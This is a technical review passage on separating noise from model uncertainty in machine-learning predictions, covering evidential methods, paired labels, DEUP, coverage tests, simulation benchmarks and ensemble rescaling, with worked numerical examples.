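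Even a perfect predictive distribution does not determine how much of its variance is noise and how much is model uncertainty. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) prove this in *Decoupled PFNs* for prior-fitted networks, which train on many synthetic data sets so that they can predict on a new one without further training. Suppose the correct prediction for a house's price is a normal distribution with a variance of 6. Uncertainty about the true mean could contribute 2 and noise 4, or they could contribute 5 and 1, or any other pair of positive numbers that add up to 6. Ordinary training scores only the distribution of the price, so all these splits get the same score.

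Bergna and colleagues note that further assumptions, structure across inputs or direct supervision can still identify the split. They use direct supervision. They generate synthetic data, so they know the true mean and noise variance at every input and can train one output on the mean and another on the variance. The resulting split should be right for real data to the extent that the real data resemble the synthetic data.

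Classification has the same difficulty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by Tomov and colleagues that different combinations of ambiguity and ignorance can lead to the same optimal class probabilities, so those probabilities alone cannot distinguish the combinations. The members of an ensemble can give different probabilities, but their disagreement depends on how they were trained and provides no new observations of the noise.

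### Evidential methods

Evidential methods train one network on ordinary labels to estimate both parts of the uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, the network outputs a distribution over possible values of the probability p. The centre is the prediction, and the width is meant to represent the epistemic part. But nobody observes p, so the loss has to score the distribution against a single label.

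A natural choice is to average the squared error (p − y)² over the distribution. This average equals

(p̄ − y)² + variance of p

where p̄ is the mean of the distribution. The variance only adds to the loss, so the best distribution has no width at all, whether the data contain ten examples or a million. Bengs and colleagues prove that every convex loss has this flaw, including log loss.

Evidential methods therefore add a penalty, λ times the divergence of the distribution from a uniform one. With squared error and a small λ, the best distribution for repeated tosses of one coin is roughly normal with a variance of λ/2. This width does not depend on the number of tosses, because the penalty is added once for each toss, so the user's choice of λ determines the epistemic uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues suggest that λ could decrease as the data grow, but object that the uncertainty would still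 be controlled externally.

In their simulations, the width did shrink with more tosses, as it would if the penalty applied once to the whole data set, but it still depended on λ. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard error of 0.016, but the entropies they report correspond to standard deviations of about 0.007 with λ at 0.1 and 0.07 with λ at 10. With λ at 0.1, the width was almost the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, although the standard error for that coin is less than half as large.

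In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to regression and counts. They conclude that a higher evidential estimate can mark a less certain input, but its size has no absolute meaning. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. They think these methods work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs and succeed in practice despite poor uncertainty estimates.

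### Two targets at the same input

Repeated measurements remove the ambiguity. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent targets at the same input, each is f(x) plus its own noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels the true mean:

y₁ − y₂ = ε₁ − ε₂

For two independent targets y₁ and y₂ at the same input, the average of (y₁ − y₂)² is twice the noise variance, so half of it is the noise variance. The formula doesn't use the network's predictions, so a biased network can't distort the result. With more than two targets per input, the usual unbiased sample variance estimates the noise variance. Lahlou and colleagues note that biologists commonly estimate noise this way from replicate experiments. They suggest training a network on the sample variances to predict the noise at new inputs.

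Pairs also reveal the size of the model's error. If neither target influenced training, we can multiply their residuals:

[y₁ − ŷ(x)] × [y₂ − ŷ(x)]

The two noise terms are independent and average zero, so the product averages [f(x) − ŷ(x)]², the squared error of the model alone. In the example with an average squared residual of 6.0, the squared differences, halved, would average 4.0, and the products would average 2.0. Subtracting the model variance of 1.2 then leaves 0.8, the squared bias that the noise estimate had included. But the products vary a lot. With 200 pairs, the estimate of 2.0 would have a standard error of about 0.4, so detecting a small bias requires many pairs.

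The two targets must not share any of the noise. If the data don't record a house's view, two sales of the same house would not work, because both prices would reflect the same view. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and differences in view account for 3 of it. Half the squared difference between the two prices would then average only 1, and the other 3 would look like model error. The pair should instead be two different houses with identical recorded measurements. Two concrete samples from one batch have the same problem, because they share whatever was unusual about that batch.

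### Predicting pairs of labels

The formula also works for yes-or-no labels. Two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half their squared difference averages p(1 − p), the noise variance.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates what repeated labels add with a network that predicts whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose it gives a probability of 50% for a large group of X-rays. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the network can't tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in either case. With two independent labels per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

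Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their network predicts both labels jointly, using ordinary log loss, and they then calculate

P(yes, yes) − P(yes)²

For the ambiguous scans, this difference is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the clear ones it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If half the scans have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, the variance of the true probabilities. An ensemble in which half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1 also has a variance of 0.16, but that variance measures disagreement among the networks rather than variation among the scans.

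The guarantee depends on calibration, which means that among inputs with the same prediction, each outcome occurs as often as predicted. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, the calculated variance equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, so it includes bias. For at least 95% of inputs with a calculated variance of 0.002, the prediction is therefore within √(0.002/0.05) = 0.2 of the true probability.

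Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also show how to correct the estimated variances for yes-or-no predictions, using a held-out set of pairs. They divide each product of residuals by the network's estimated variance and average the results. An average above 1 means the estimates are too small, and an upper confidence limit on this average gives a safe factor for enlarging them. This method requires no assumptions about the true probabilities, but the confidence intervals are wide. Their illustration used a million pairs and a minimum variance of 0.0004, so even a perfect network would have 95% intervals of at least ±0.09.

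The test of pair prediction used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. The share of people who chose each class served as its true probability. A harder version of the test added classes and scrambled the centre of each photograph. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual value, summed over classes.

| Method | Standard, estimated | Standard, actual | Harder, estimated | Harder, actual |
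|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed the same on the harder version while its actual error nearly tripled. Some of this shortfall is data variance, which deep ensembles omit, and the experiment doesn't show how much is bias. The comparison was fair in its use of labels because the other methods trained on the same two labels per photograph, treating them as separate examples. On this small data set, pair prediction sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with an extra penalty.

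Their method also works for text. They trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, then had it generate statements. They divided each statement's original probability by its probability as a second answer when the same statement was already given as the first. If the model has learned the digit, the first answer doesn't change the probability, so the ratio is 1. For a digit it had not learned, "Sure, that's six" became about four times as likely as a second answer, so the ratio was about 0.25. If the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average ratio. This limit mostly held in the tests, but some malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more, which calibrated predictions cannot produce.

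### More than two labels

Pairs of labels determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group. That is enough to find the average of p(1 − p), but not the average entropy. Suppose half the scans in one group have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. In a second group, 36% of the scans have a true probability of 0.5, and the rest are certain, split evenly between yes and no. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. Yet the average entropy is 0.325 nats in the first group and 0.250 in the second. Four labels per scan would distinguish the two groups.

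Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to any number of labels. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the distribution of probabilities it predicts matches the distribution of true probabilities among all inputs with that prediction. They prove, with no assumptions about the data, that the average entropy of the predicted probabilities then equals the true average entropy of those inputs. The guarantee holds only on average across inputs with the same prediction, so if these include both ambiguous and clear scans, the noise estimate is too low for the ambiguous ones and too high for the clear ones.

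An existing network can gain this property without retraining. Ahdritz and colleagues group inputs by the network's prediction, collect k labels for each input in a calibration set, and record the share of each input's labels in each class. The shares from all the inputs in a group form that group's predicted distribution. They used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and half for testing, with 100 groups based on the most likely class and its probability. The noise estimates became more accurate as k increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped.

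When k, the number of labels per scan, is small, the estimated entropy is too low on average. If a scan is equally likely to be labeled as either of two classes, its true entropy is 0.693 nats. With two labels, the estimate is zero when they agree and 0.693 when they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.347, half the correct value. With five labels, the average is 0.577.

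The results also separated two kinds of difficult photograph. Those with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects from unusual angles or in close-up, which people recognised easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were generally low quality or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

To estimate a group's distribution to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the proof requires about 8,200 inputs with two labels each if there are 10 classes, and almost 13 million with ten labels each. For yes-or-no questions with ten labels per input, about 2,100 inputs are enough. The experiment used far less data than the proof requires, with 5,000 calibration images for 100 groups. Labeling an input twice also uses a label that could have gone to a new input, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to balance the two.

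Some outcomes cannot be repeated, and Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome. Asking a second doctor for an opinion measures disagreement between doctors, which may be larger or smaller than the randomness in the outcome.

Mukherjee and colleagues use several people's labels differently, to train separate outputs for the two kinds of uncertainty. One output is trained to predict the entropy of the labels, and the other to predict the size of the prediction error. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. But the prediction error still includes noise. If a label is a toss-up, even a perfect prediction of 0.5 misses it by 0.5 every time, and the epistemic output is trained to count that error as model uncertainty.

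### Predicting the excess error

Lahlou and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the noise. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction or DEUP, trains a second network to predict the first network's squared error from its errors on held-out examples. The epistemic estimate is

predicted squared error − noise variance

Subtracting a noise variance of 4.0 from a squared error of 6.0 leaves 2.0, which is the bias and the random model error together. For classification with log loss, the same subtraction gives the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

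The result is accurate only if the noise estimate is. With the 4.8 obtained from residuals, DEUP would give 1.2 and again leave out the bias. With a learned variance of 6.0 from a mean-variance network, it would give zero. The noise estimate therefore has to come from another source, such as repeated targets or the known precision of a measuring instrument. If the targets have no noise, as in many computer simulations, there is nothing to subtract. When the noise is unknown, Lahlou and colleagues suggest using the whole predicted error as an upper limit. That can still rank inputs by model error if the noise is about the same everywhere, but otherwise it will rank noisy inputs too high.

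The DEUP paper demonstrates the method with a Gaussian process, a model that fits smooth curves and gives a standard deviation at every input. The model was fitted to points at both ends of a range, and its standard deviation was far too small to cover the true curve in the gap between them. After training on held-out errors, DEUP gave much larger and more realistic estimates there.

The error predictor needs errors from the regions that matter and must generalise from them to new inputs. Errors measured earlier also go out of date as the training set grows. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor additional information, such as the density of the training data around an input and the model variance there. In their tests, the input alone was not enough to predict the error well.

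Where pairs of held-out targets are available, the error predictor can train directly on the product of the two residuals. This product averages to the model's squared error without the noise, so no subtraction is needed.

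## Testing whether the estimates are right

Repeated targets at the same input provide a direct check on a noise estimate, but most data sets have only one target per input. The usual tests compare predictions with those single targets, which can show whether the total uncertainty is right but not whether it is split correctly between noise and model uncertainty. To test the split, researchers simulate data with a known answer, collect extra labels, or change the training data and see which estimate changes.

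### Coverage and scores on held-out data

The simplest test counts how many held-out targets fall inside their prediction intervals. As in Heskes's experiment, the result depends on the total variance, so errors in the noise and model uncertainty estimates can cancel without affecting coverage. Proper scores such as the Gaussian log-likelihood have the same limitation when they score one input at a time, because they use only the predicted mean and the total variance. Scoring joint predictions for several inputs, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, avoids this limitation.

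Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, add that the log-likelihood also rises with accuracy, so a method can score higher despite worse uncertainty estimates. Suppose one network has an average squared error of 4 but predicts a variance of 8, while another has an average squared error of 9 and correctly predicts 9. The first has a Gaussian loss of 1.29 and the second 1.60, so the network with the wrong variance scores better. In the paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout, the method's likelihoods were as good as or better than those of its rivals on ten data sets, but it also made smaller errors on nine of them.

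Average coverage can also hide local failures. If 80% intervals contain every price for cheap houses but only 60% of prices for expensive ones, and each group makes up half of the test set, the average coverage is exactly 80%. Sluijterman and colleagues produced a similar case by simulating noise that grew towards both ends of the input range and applying two methods that assume equal noise everywhere. The 90% prediction intervals from a bootstrap contained 86% of new targets, and those from Monte Carlo dropout contained 83%. The bootstrap's average coverage was closer to 90%, but its coverage varied much more from input to input. At a typical input, it was about 10 percentage points away from 90%, compared with 7 for dropout.

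Confidence intervals are also hard to check on a single data set, even when the true mean is known. Suppose the true relation is a line through the origin, y = ax, and a perfect procedure gives a 95% confidence interval for the slope a. The resulting intervals for the mean are correct at every input if the slope interval contains the true slope, and wrong everywhere except at zero if it doesn't. Coverage on one data set is therefore about 100% or 0% rather than 95%, because the same error in the slope affects every prediction. A neural network's errors at different inputs are also dependent, but less strongly.

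### Pointwise coverage in simulations

Sluijterman and colleagues therefore recommend simulating many data sets from a known mean and noise variance, training new networks on each one, and constructing intervals at the same test inputs. For each input, they calculate the share of data sets in which the confidence interval contains the true mean. They summarize the results with a Brier score, the average squared difference between these shares and the intended coverage. In the house example, coverage is off by 20 percentage points at every input, so the score is 0.04 even though the average coverage is perfect.

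Prediction intervals do not even require simulated test targets. If the noise is normal, the chance that a new target falls between L and U is

Φ([U − f(x)] / σ(x)) − Φ([L − f(x)] / σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise. For a true mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and an interval from 7 to 15, this gives 92.7%.

In one simulation with constant noise, both methods had nearly correct prediction intervals in all 100 data sets. But their confidence intervals contained the true mean in every data set at some inputs and in almost none at others. The noise was large enough to hide the errors in the estimated model variance. Dropout also treats the noise variance as a setting, which Sluijterman and colleagues had tuned until the coverage was right.

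A second simulation used 250 training points, with few near the middle of the range. Dropout's 80% prediction intervals contained 83.1% of targets and the bootstrap's contained 86.8%, so dropout was closer to the intended 80%. But where data were scarce, the bootstrap's confidence intervals widened, as they should, while dropout's narrowed.

An artificial curve may not resemble real data, so a more realistic simulation keeps the inputs of a real data set and uses two random forests to supply the true mean and noise variance, as in the tests of Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles. On a simulation of this kind based on Boston house prices, 80% prediction intervals had similar Brier scores for the bootstrap (0.034) and dropout (0.029). For confidence intervals, the scores were 0.147 and 0.042, which means their coverage was typically off by about 38 percentage points for the bootstrap and 20 for dropout.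 The prediction intervals barely showed this difference between the methods.

Such a simulation is probably easier than the real problem. The forests had 100 trees, each with at most three splits in a row, so they could represent only fairly simple relations. The second forest was fitted to the first one's residuals, so any real structure the first forest missed became noise in the simulation. A network may therefore have less bias on the simulated data than on the original. Even so, Sluijterman and colleagues found large biases at some simulated inputs, and these explain some of the low coverage of their own intervals. The simulation also keeps the inputs fixed, assumes normal noise and treats the examples as independent, so it cannot show what happens when those assumptions fail. It also takes a lot of computation, since 100 data sets with 50 bootstrap networks each require training 5,000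 networks.

### Human disagreement and a benchmark of splits

For images and text, labels from several people can be used in place of the true class probabilities. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used this approach to compare nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained network for 50 passes through the data and repeated each method with five seeds. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

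On ImageNet, the uncertainty estimates from almost all the methods had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels. The highest achievable correlation is unknown, but it is below 1 because people agreed completely on many images, which leaves those images tied at zero entropy.

Twelve of the methods produce a distribution of predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information (the epistemic estimate). The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve methods. Small ensembles may contribute to this correlation, because confident predictions leave little room for mutual information. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were also a poor guide to what each estimate could predict. The epistemic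 estimates predicted human disagreement notably well, and the aleatoric estimates were almost always better at detecting corrupted images.

Mucsányi and colleagues recognise that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks learn less about them. To measure it, they replaced the estimated noise with the entropy of the human labels and correlated that with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute the higher values to the formulas. But 0.45 is not a true upper limit on the unavoidable correlation, because errors in the epistemic estimates could make the measured value too high or too low.

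They also found two separate estimators whose rank correlation was only 0.15. The noise estimate was the entropy of one ordinary network's prediction. The epistemic estimate was a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to human disagreement and was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been tuned on similarly corrupted images. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

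A low correlation between the estimates of noise and model uncertainty is not enough to show that they are right, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the noise estimate. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports correlations of −0.14 to 0.22 for text classifiers that calculate the two estimates in separate parts of the network. But the noise estimate was only weakly related to disagreement among annotators on two of the three data sets, and unrelated to it on the third.

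Training a model on human disagreement can improve its noise estimates. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a noise output trained this way had a correlation of 0.785 with human disagreement on restaurant reviews. Removing that output reduced the correlation to 0.356 and left the epistemic estimate's score unchanged.

### Why the two parts can be correlated

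In regression, noisier targets make the true mean harder to learn. The variance of the average of n independent targets is the noise variance divided by n. If the noise variance is 1 for cheap houses and 9 for expensive ones, with nine of each in the data, the model variances are 0.11 and 1. With the same number of examples for every type of house, noise variance and model variance would have a true rank correlation of 1, which a perfect estimator would reproduce. Uneven data can reverse the order. With 3 cheap houses and 81 expensive ones, the model variances are 0.33 and 0.11.

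This reason applies less to mutual information. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, the share of positive labels among n examples has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Jain and Bates's approximation divides the variance by 2p(1 − p), which leaves

mutual information ≈ 1 / (2n)

Label noise cancels out of the mutual information, so a toss-up and a fairly predictable outcome have about the same mutual information if they have the same number of examples. A high correlation between average entropy and mutual information must therefore have another cause, such as the shortage of ambiguous images in ImageNet.

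de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. They conclude that the correlation between estimates is not a valid test, and that a high value on a complex data set such as ImageNet is a sign of a well-calibrated model. The first conclusion follows, but the second does not, because two copies of one bad estimate would also be perfectly correlated.

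### Changing the data and watching the estimates

de Jong and colleagues instead change one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change the epistemic estimate and leave the noise estimate alone. In the other they scramble between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should raise the noise estimate and leave the epistemic one alone. They then correlate each average estimate with the loss of accuracy. Both halves of the test are necessary, because an estimate of total uncertainty rises in both experiments and could pass as either part if nobody checked that it also stays still when it should.

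The table gives the size of these correlations, ignoring their sign, for deep ensembles with the entropy formula.

| Networks | Noise estimate, scrambled labels (ideal 1) | Epistemic estimate, less data (ideal 1) | Noise estimate, less data (ideal 0) | Epistemic estimate, scrambled labels (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.312 |
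| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.975 | 0.734 | 0.904 | 0.985 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests and the noise estimate failed one. The pretrained networks did much worse, and all their epistemic estimates were small. All three members of that ensemble started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made their predictions similar. Mucsányi and colleagues also used a pretrained network for ImageNet, so pretraining may have raised their correlations. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because they found even higher correlations on CIFAR-10, where they trained their networks from scratch.

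The two groups found that the noise estimate moved in opposite directions as the training data increased. In Mucsányi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensembles, the average entropy fell from 0.235 with 10% of the data to 0.084 with all of it, and Wimmer and colleagues had seen a similar fall. In de Jong and colleagues' networks, trained from scratch on the same photographs, the estimate rose. They had used more training passes for smaller datasets, up to 100 times as many with 1% of the data. The networks trained on little data may have memorised their examples and become overconfident, which would make the noise look small. Either way, the estimate is supposed to describe the photographs, but it depends on how much data the network saw and how long it trained.

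The label-scrambling test is fairer to some measures than to others. Mutual information should stay roughly constant, by the calculation above, but a variance of predicted probabilities should change when the labels become noisier, so a correct estimate of model variance could fail the test. Correlation also measures how consistently an estimate changes rather than by how much, so an average entropy that rose from 0.500 to 0.505 in even steps could score as badly as one that doubled. *Not Just How Much, But Where* replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and uses a relative ratio instead of correlation. A ratio of 0 means that the added noise doesn't affect the epistemic estimate, 1 means that the two estimates are fully entangled, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

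All these experiments measure averages over a whole data set. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate could respond correctly on average and still assign the uncertainty to the wrong photographs.

### Comparing with a known posterior

Testing the estimates for individual inputs requires knowing the true noise and model uncertainty at each one. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues obtain these by simulation in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They keep the inputs of 13 real data sets, draw a true curve from a known prior distribution, and add noise of known size. They can then use the training sample to calculate the posterior, which gives the probability of each possible curve given that sample.

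Their target for the epistemic estimate is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the plausible true means. Suppose 9 and 11 are equally plausible at some input and the network predicts 12. The squared distances are 9 and 1, which average 5. Of this, 1 is the variance of the plausible means. The other 4 is the squared distance from their average, 10, to the prediction, and it plays the role of bias for this particular network.

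Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, which combined 13 data sets with three kinds of prior, four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage. Rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the noise estimates, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best, and an evidential network and DEUP did worst. Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the variance of the plausible means than with the full target, so the methods failed to capture the networks' own errors.

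The true noise variance and the true variance of the plausible means had an average rank correlation of 0.42. A deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value. The correlation between the estimates exceeded the true one by 0.15 for an evidential network and by 0.58 for one tree-based method. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, the entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported. The comparison is indirect because the new benchmark covers regression on tables of numbers, while the old one covered classification of photographs. When the target also includes the network's own error, most of the estimates are still too strongly correlated. Ranking the methods by excess correlation gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy, so the correlations do not identify the best methods.

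These results depend on the priors, just as the earlier simulations depended on their random forests. Methods did somewhat better when the true curve came from a prior like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors.

### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Many papers test an epistemic estimate by checking whether it is higher for inputs unlike the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues also use this test, because they consider the true model variance impractical to measure. But the test depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the result. An unfamiliar input can also have little model uncertainty. For example, if the true relation is known to be a straight line and the data determine its slope precisely, predictions can be accurate well beyond the range of the data.

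Wizgall and colleagues show how much the test result depends on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. They trained their methods on white wines and measured how well the epistemic estimates distinguished red wines from new white ones. Most red wines are far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, so distance from the training data alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on this task as they did against the known truth.

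They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, and the agreement largely disappeared. Two ensembles of networks were the best detectors, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.64. The two methods that had followed the true uncertainty most closely scored 0.53 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. A user who judged the methods by the second task alone would have chosen the ensembles, even though their estimates for white wines were much less accurate.

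Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs. The intervals can widen because the targets are noisy, and the assumptions behind them are least likely to hold where there are few data. They suggest combining the intervals with a separate method designed for that task.

### Rescaling the two parts

If a test shows that the total is wrong, held-out data can also help correct it. Folie and Hutchinson (2022), in *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, use a single correction factor. They divide each out-of-bag error by the standard deviation of the predictions for that example, and set the factor to the value that 68.3% of these ratios stay below. Multiplying the standard deviation by this factor gives an interval meant to contain 68.3% of new targets.

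The rescaled spread describes the total error and no longer estimates the model variance. If the noise variance is 4 and the model variance is 1, rescaling multiplies the spread by about √5. At an input with the same noise but a model variance of 4, the method gives a total variance of about 20 when the correct total is 8. In the tests, coverage was consistently close to 68%, but on real data a few errors were much larger than expected from the intervals.

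Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use separate factors for the two parts in classification. They work with logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. If fⱼ is the logit vector of member j and f̄ is the average over members, the adjusted logits are

[f̄ + c₂(fⱼ − f̄)] / c₁

A larger c₁ makes every member less confident, and a larger c₂ moves their predictions further apart. The method tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data. This requires only the members' predictions, so the members don't have to be retrained.

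Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, or odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Setting c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 2 changes the odds to 27 to 1 and 1 to 3. The probabilities become 0.96 and 0.25, and their average falls from 0.70 to 0.61. At another input, where both members give 0.7, c₂ has no effect. Ordinary temperature scaling would adjust both predictions identically, because it applies one factor to the averaged prediction, which is 0.7 at both inputs.

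In tests on text classification, the method lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. An adjusted ensemble of five models could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. Heiss and colleagues note that Azizi and colleagues have applied the same idea to regression.

Log loss still measures only the total, so the fitted factors are correct for the noise and the spread separately only if each estimate is wrong by the same factor at every input. For example, a regression model might estimate a noise variance of 4 everywhere, with a spread of 1 at some inputs and 4 at others. If the held-out squared errors average 6 and 12, no single factor fits both, but doubling the spread does, giving 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 + 8 = 12. The spread could also have been right, with true noise variances of 5 and 8. The two-factor method excludes this second explanation by assumption.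 Measuring the target repeatedly at a few inputs of each kind would show which explanation is correct.

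## Deciding what would reduce the uncertainty

People usually split uncertainty into parts to decide what to do next. More data, extra training runs and a better measuring instrument each reduce a different part of the error, so a wrong split can lead someone to choose the wrong remedy.

### Matching actions to parts

Suppose the average of five networks predicts house prices with an expected squared error of 6.0. The noise variance is 4.0, the squared bias is 0.8 and the data variance is 0.9. Averaging reduces the seed variance from 1.5 for a single network to 0.3. The table shows how each action would change this error if nothing else changed.

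| Action | Part it reduces | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 20 networks instead of 5 | Seed variance | 0.3 to 0.075 | 5.78 |
| Collect four times as much data of the same kind | Data variance | 0.9 to 0.225 | 5.33 |
| Use a model that can fit the true relation | Bias | 0.8 to 0 | 5.20 |
| Record a missing input, such as the view | Noise | 4.0 to 1.0 | 3.00 |
| Average two independent records of each price | Noise from recording errors | 0.5 to 0.25 | 5.75 |
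| Abstain and call a professional valuer | None | None | 6.00 |

In practice, more data usually reduces the bias and the seed variance too, and a more flexible model often has a higher variance. The data variance may also fall more slowly than the table assumes. At the slower rate in the protein experiment, four times as much data would only halve the data variance, leaving a total of 5.55.

Recording errors count as noise when the goal is to predict the recorded price, but a buyer cares about the true price. More accurate records help the buyer only by giving the network cleaner training targets.

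The decision to abstain depends on the total expected squared error. If a professional valuation costs as much as a squared error of 5, it is worth paying for when the total is 6.0. Splitting the total into noise and model uncertainty shows whether something else could bring it below 5 first. Here, recording the view is the only single action that would.

A learning curve can show whether more data would help without splitting the error into components. In this example, training on half the data would raise the data variance to about 1.8 and the total error from 6.0 to about 6.9. Doubling the full data set should reduce the error by about half of that 0.9 difference, or 0.45. If more data also reduces the bias, the difference will include that reduction, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy data.

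### Recording a missing variable

Suppose that among houses with identical recorded measurements, one in four has a view. Those with a view sell for 13 on average and the others for 9, and prices within each group have a variance of 1. A network that doesn't know about the view can do no better than predict the overall average, 10. By the law of total variance, its noise variance is

1 + (¼ × 3² + ¾ × 1²) = 1 + 3 = 4

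Once the data include the view, the network can predict 13 or 9, and the noise variance falls to 1. The houses and their prices are the same as before, but three quarters of the "noise" has become predictable. Noise variance therefore depends on which inputs the network receives. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks random until someone knows the coin's full physical state.

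Adding a variable also increases the model variance, because the network has more to learn. With 40 such houses, the average price has a variance of 4/40 = 0.1. If we split them into groups of 10 and 30 by a variable that has nothing to do with price, the variances of the two averages are 0.4 and 0.13. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.2, so the model variance doubles. Adding the view reduces the noise variance by more than it increases the model variance.

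The original data cannot show whether a useful variable is missing. Repeated targets would give the correct noise variance of 4, but they would not show that the view explains most of it. Testing a candidate variable on a small sample first takes less work than collecting it for every house. For example, one can look up which of a few dozen held-out houses have a view and check whether the network's errors differ between the two groups.

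### Competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show that several definitions of epistemic uncertainty that researchers use conflict even in very simple cases. Their main example is a yes-or-no outcome for which only two models remain plausible, one giving it a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. A second example is a straight line fitted to a curve.

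For the second case, suppose the true relation is y = x² with no noise, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the data are unlimited. The best straight line is flat at y = 1/3, with an average squared error of 0.089. The table applies five definitions to both cases.

| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Outcome has probability 0 or 1 | Straight line, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
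| Disagreement among plausible models | Highest possible | Zero |
| Number of plausible models | Close to zero | Zero |
| Distance from the training data | Depends on the data nearby | Low |
| What remains after subtracting the true noise | Highest possible | 0.089 |
| What more data of the same kind removes | Highest possible, if the data include such cases | Zero |

The first case is the one behind Wimmer and colleagues' objection to mutual information, which is highest there even though only two models remain.

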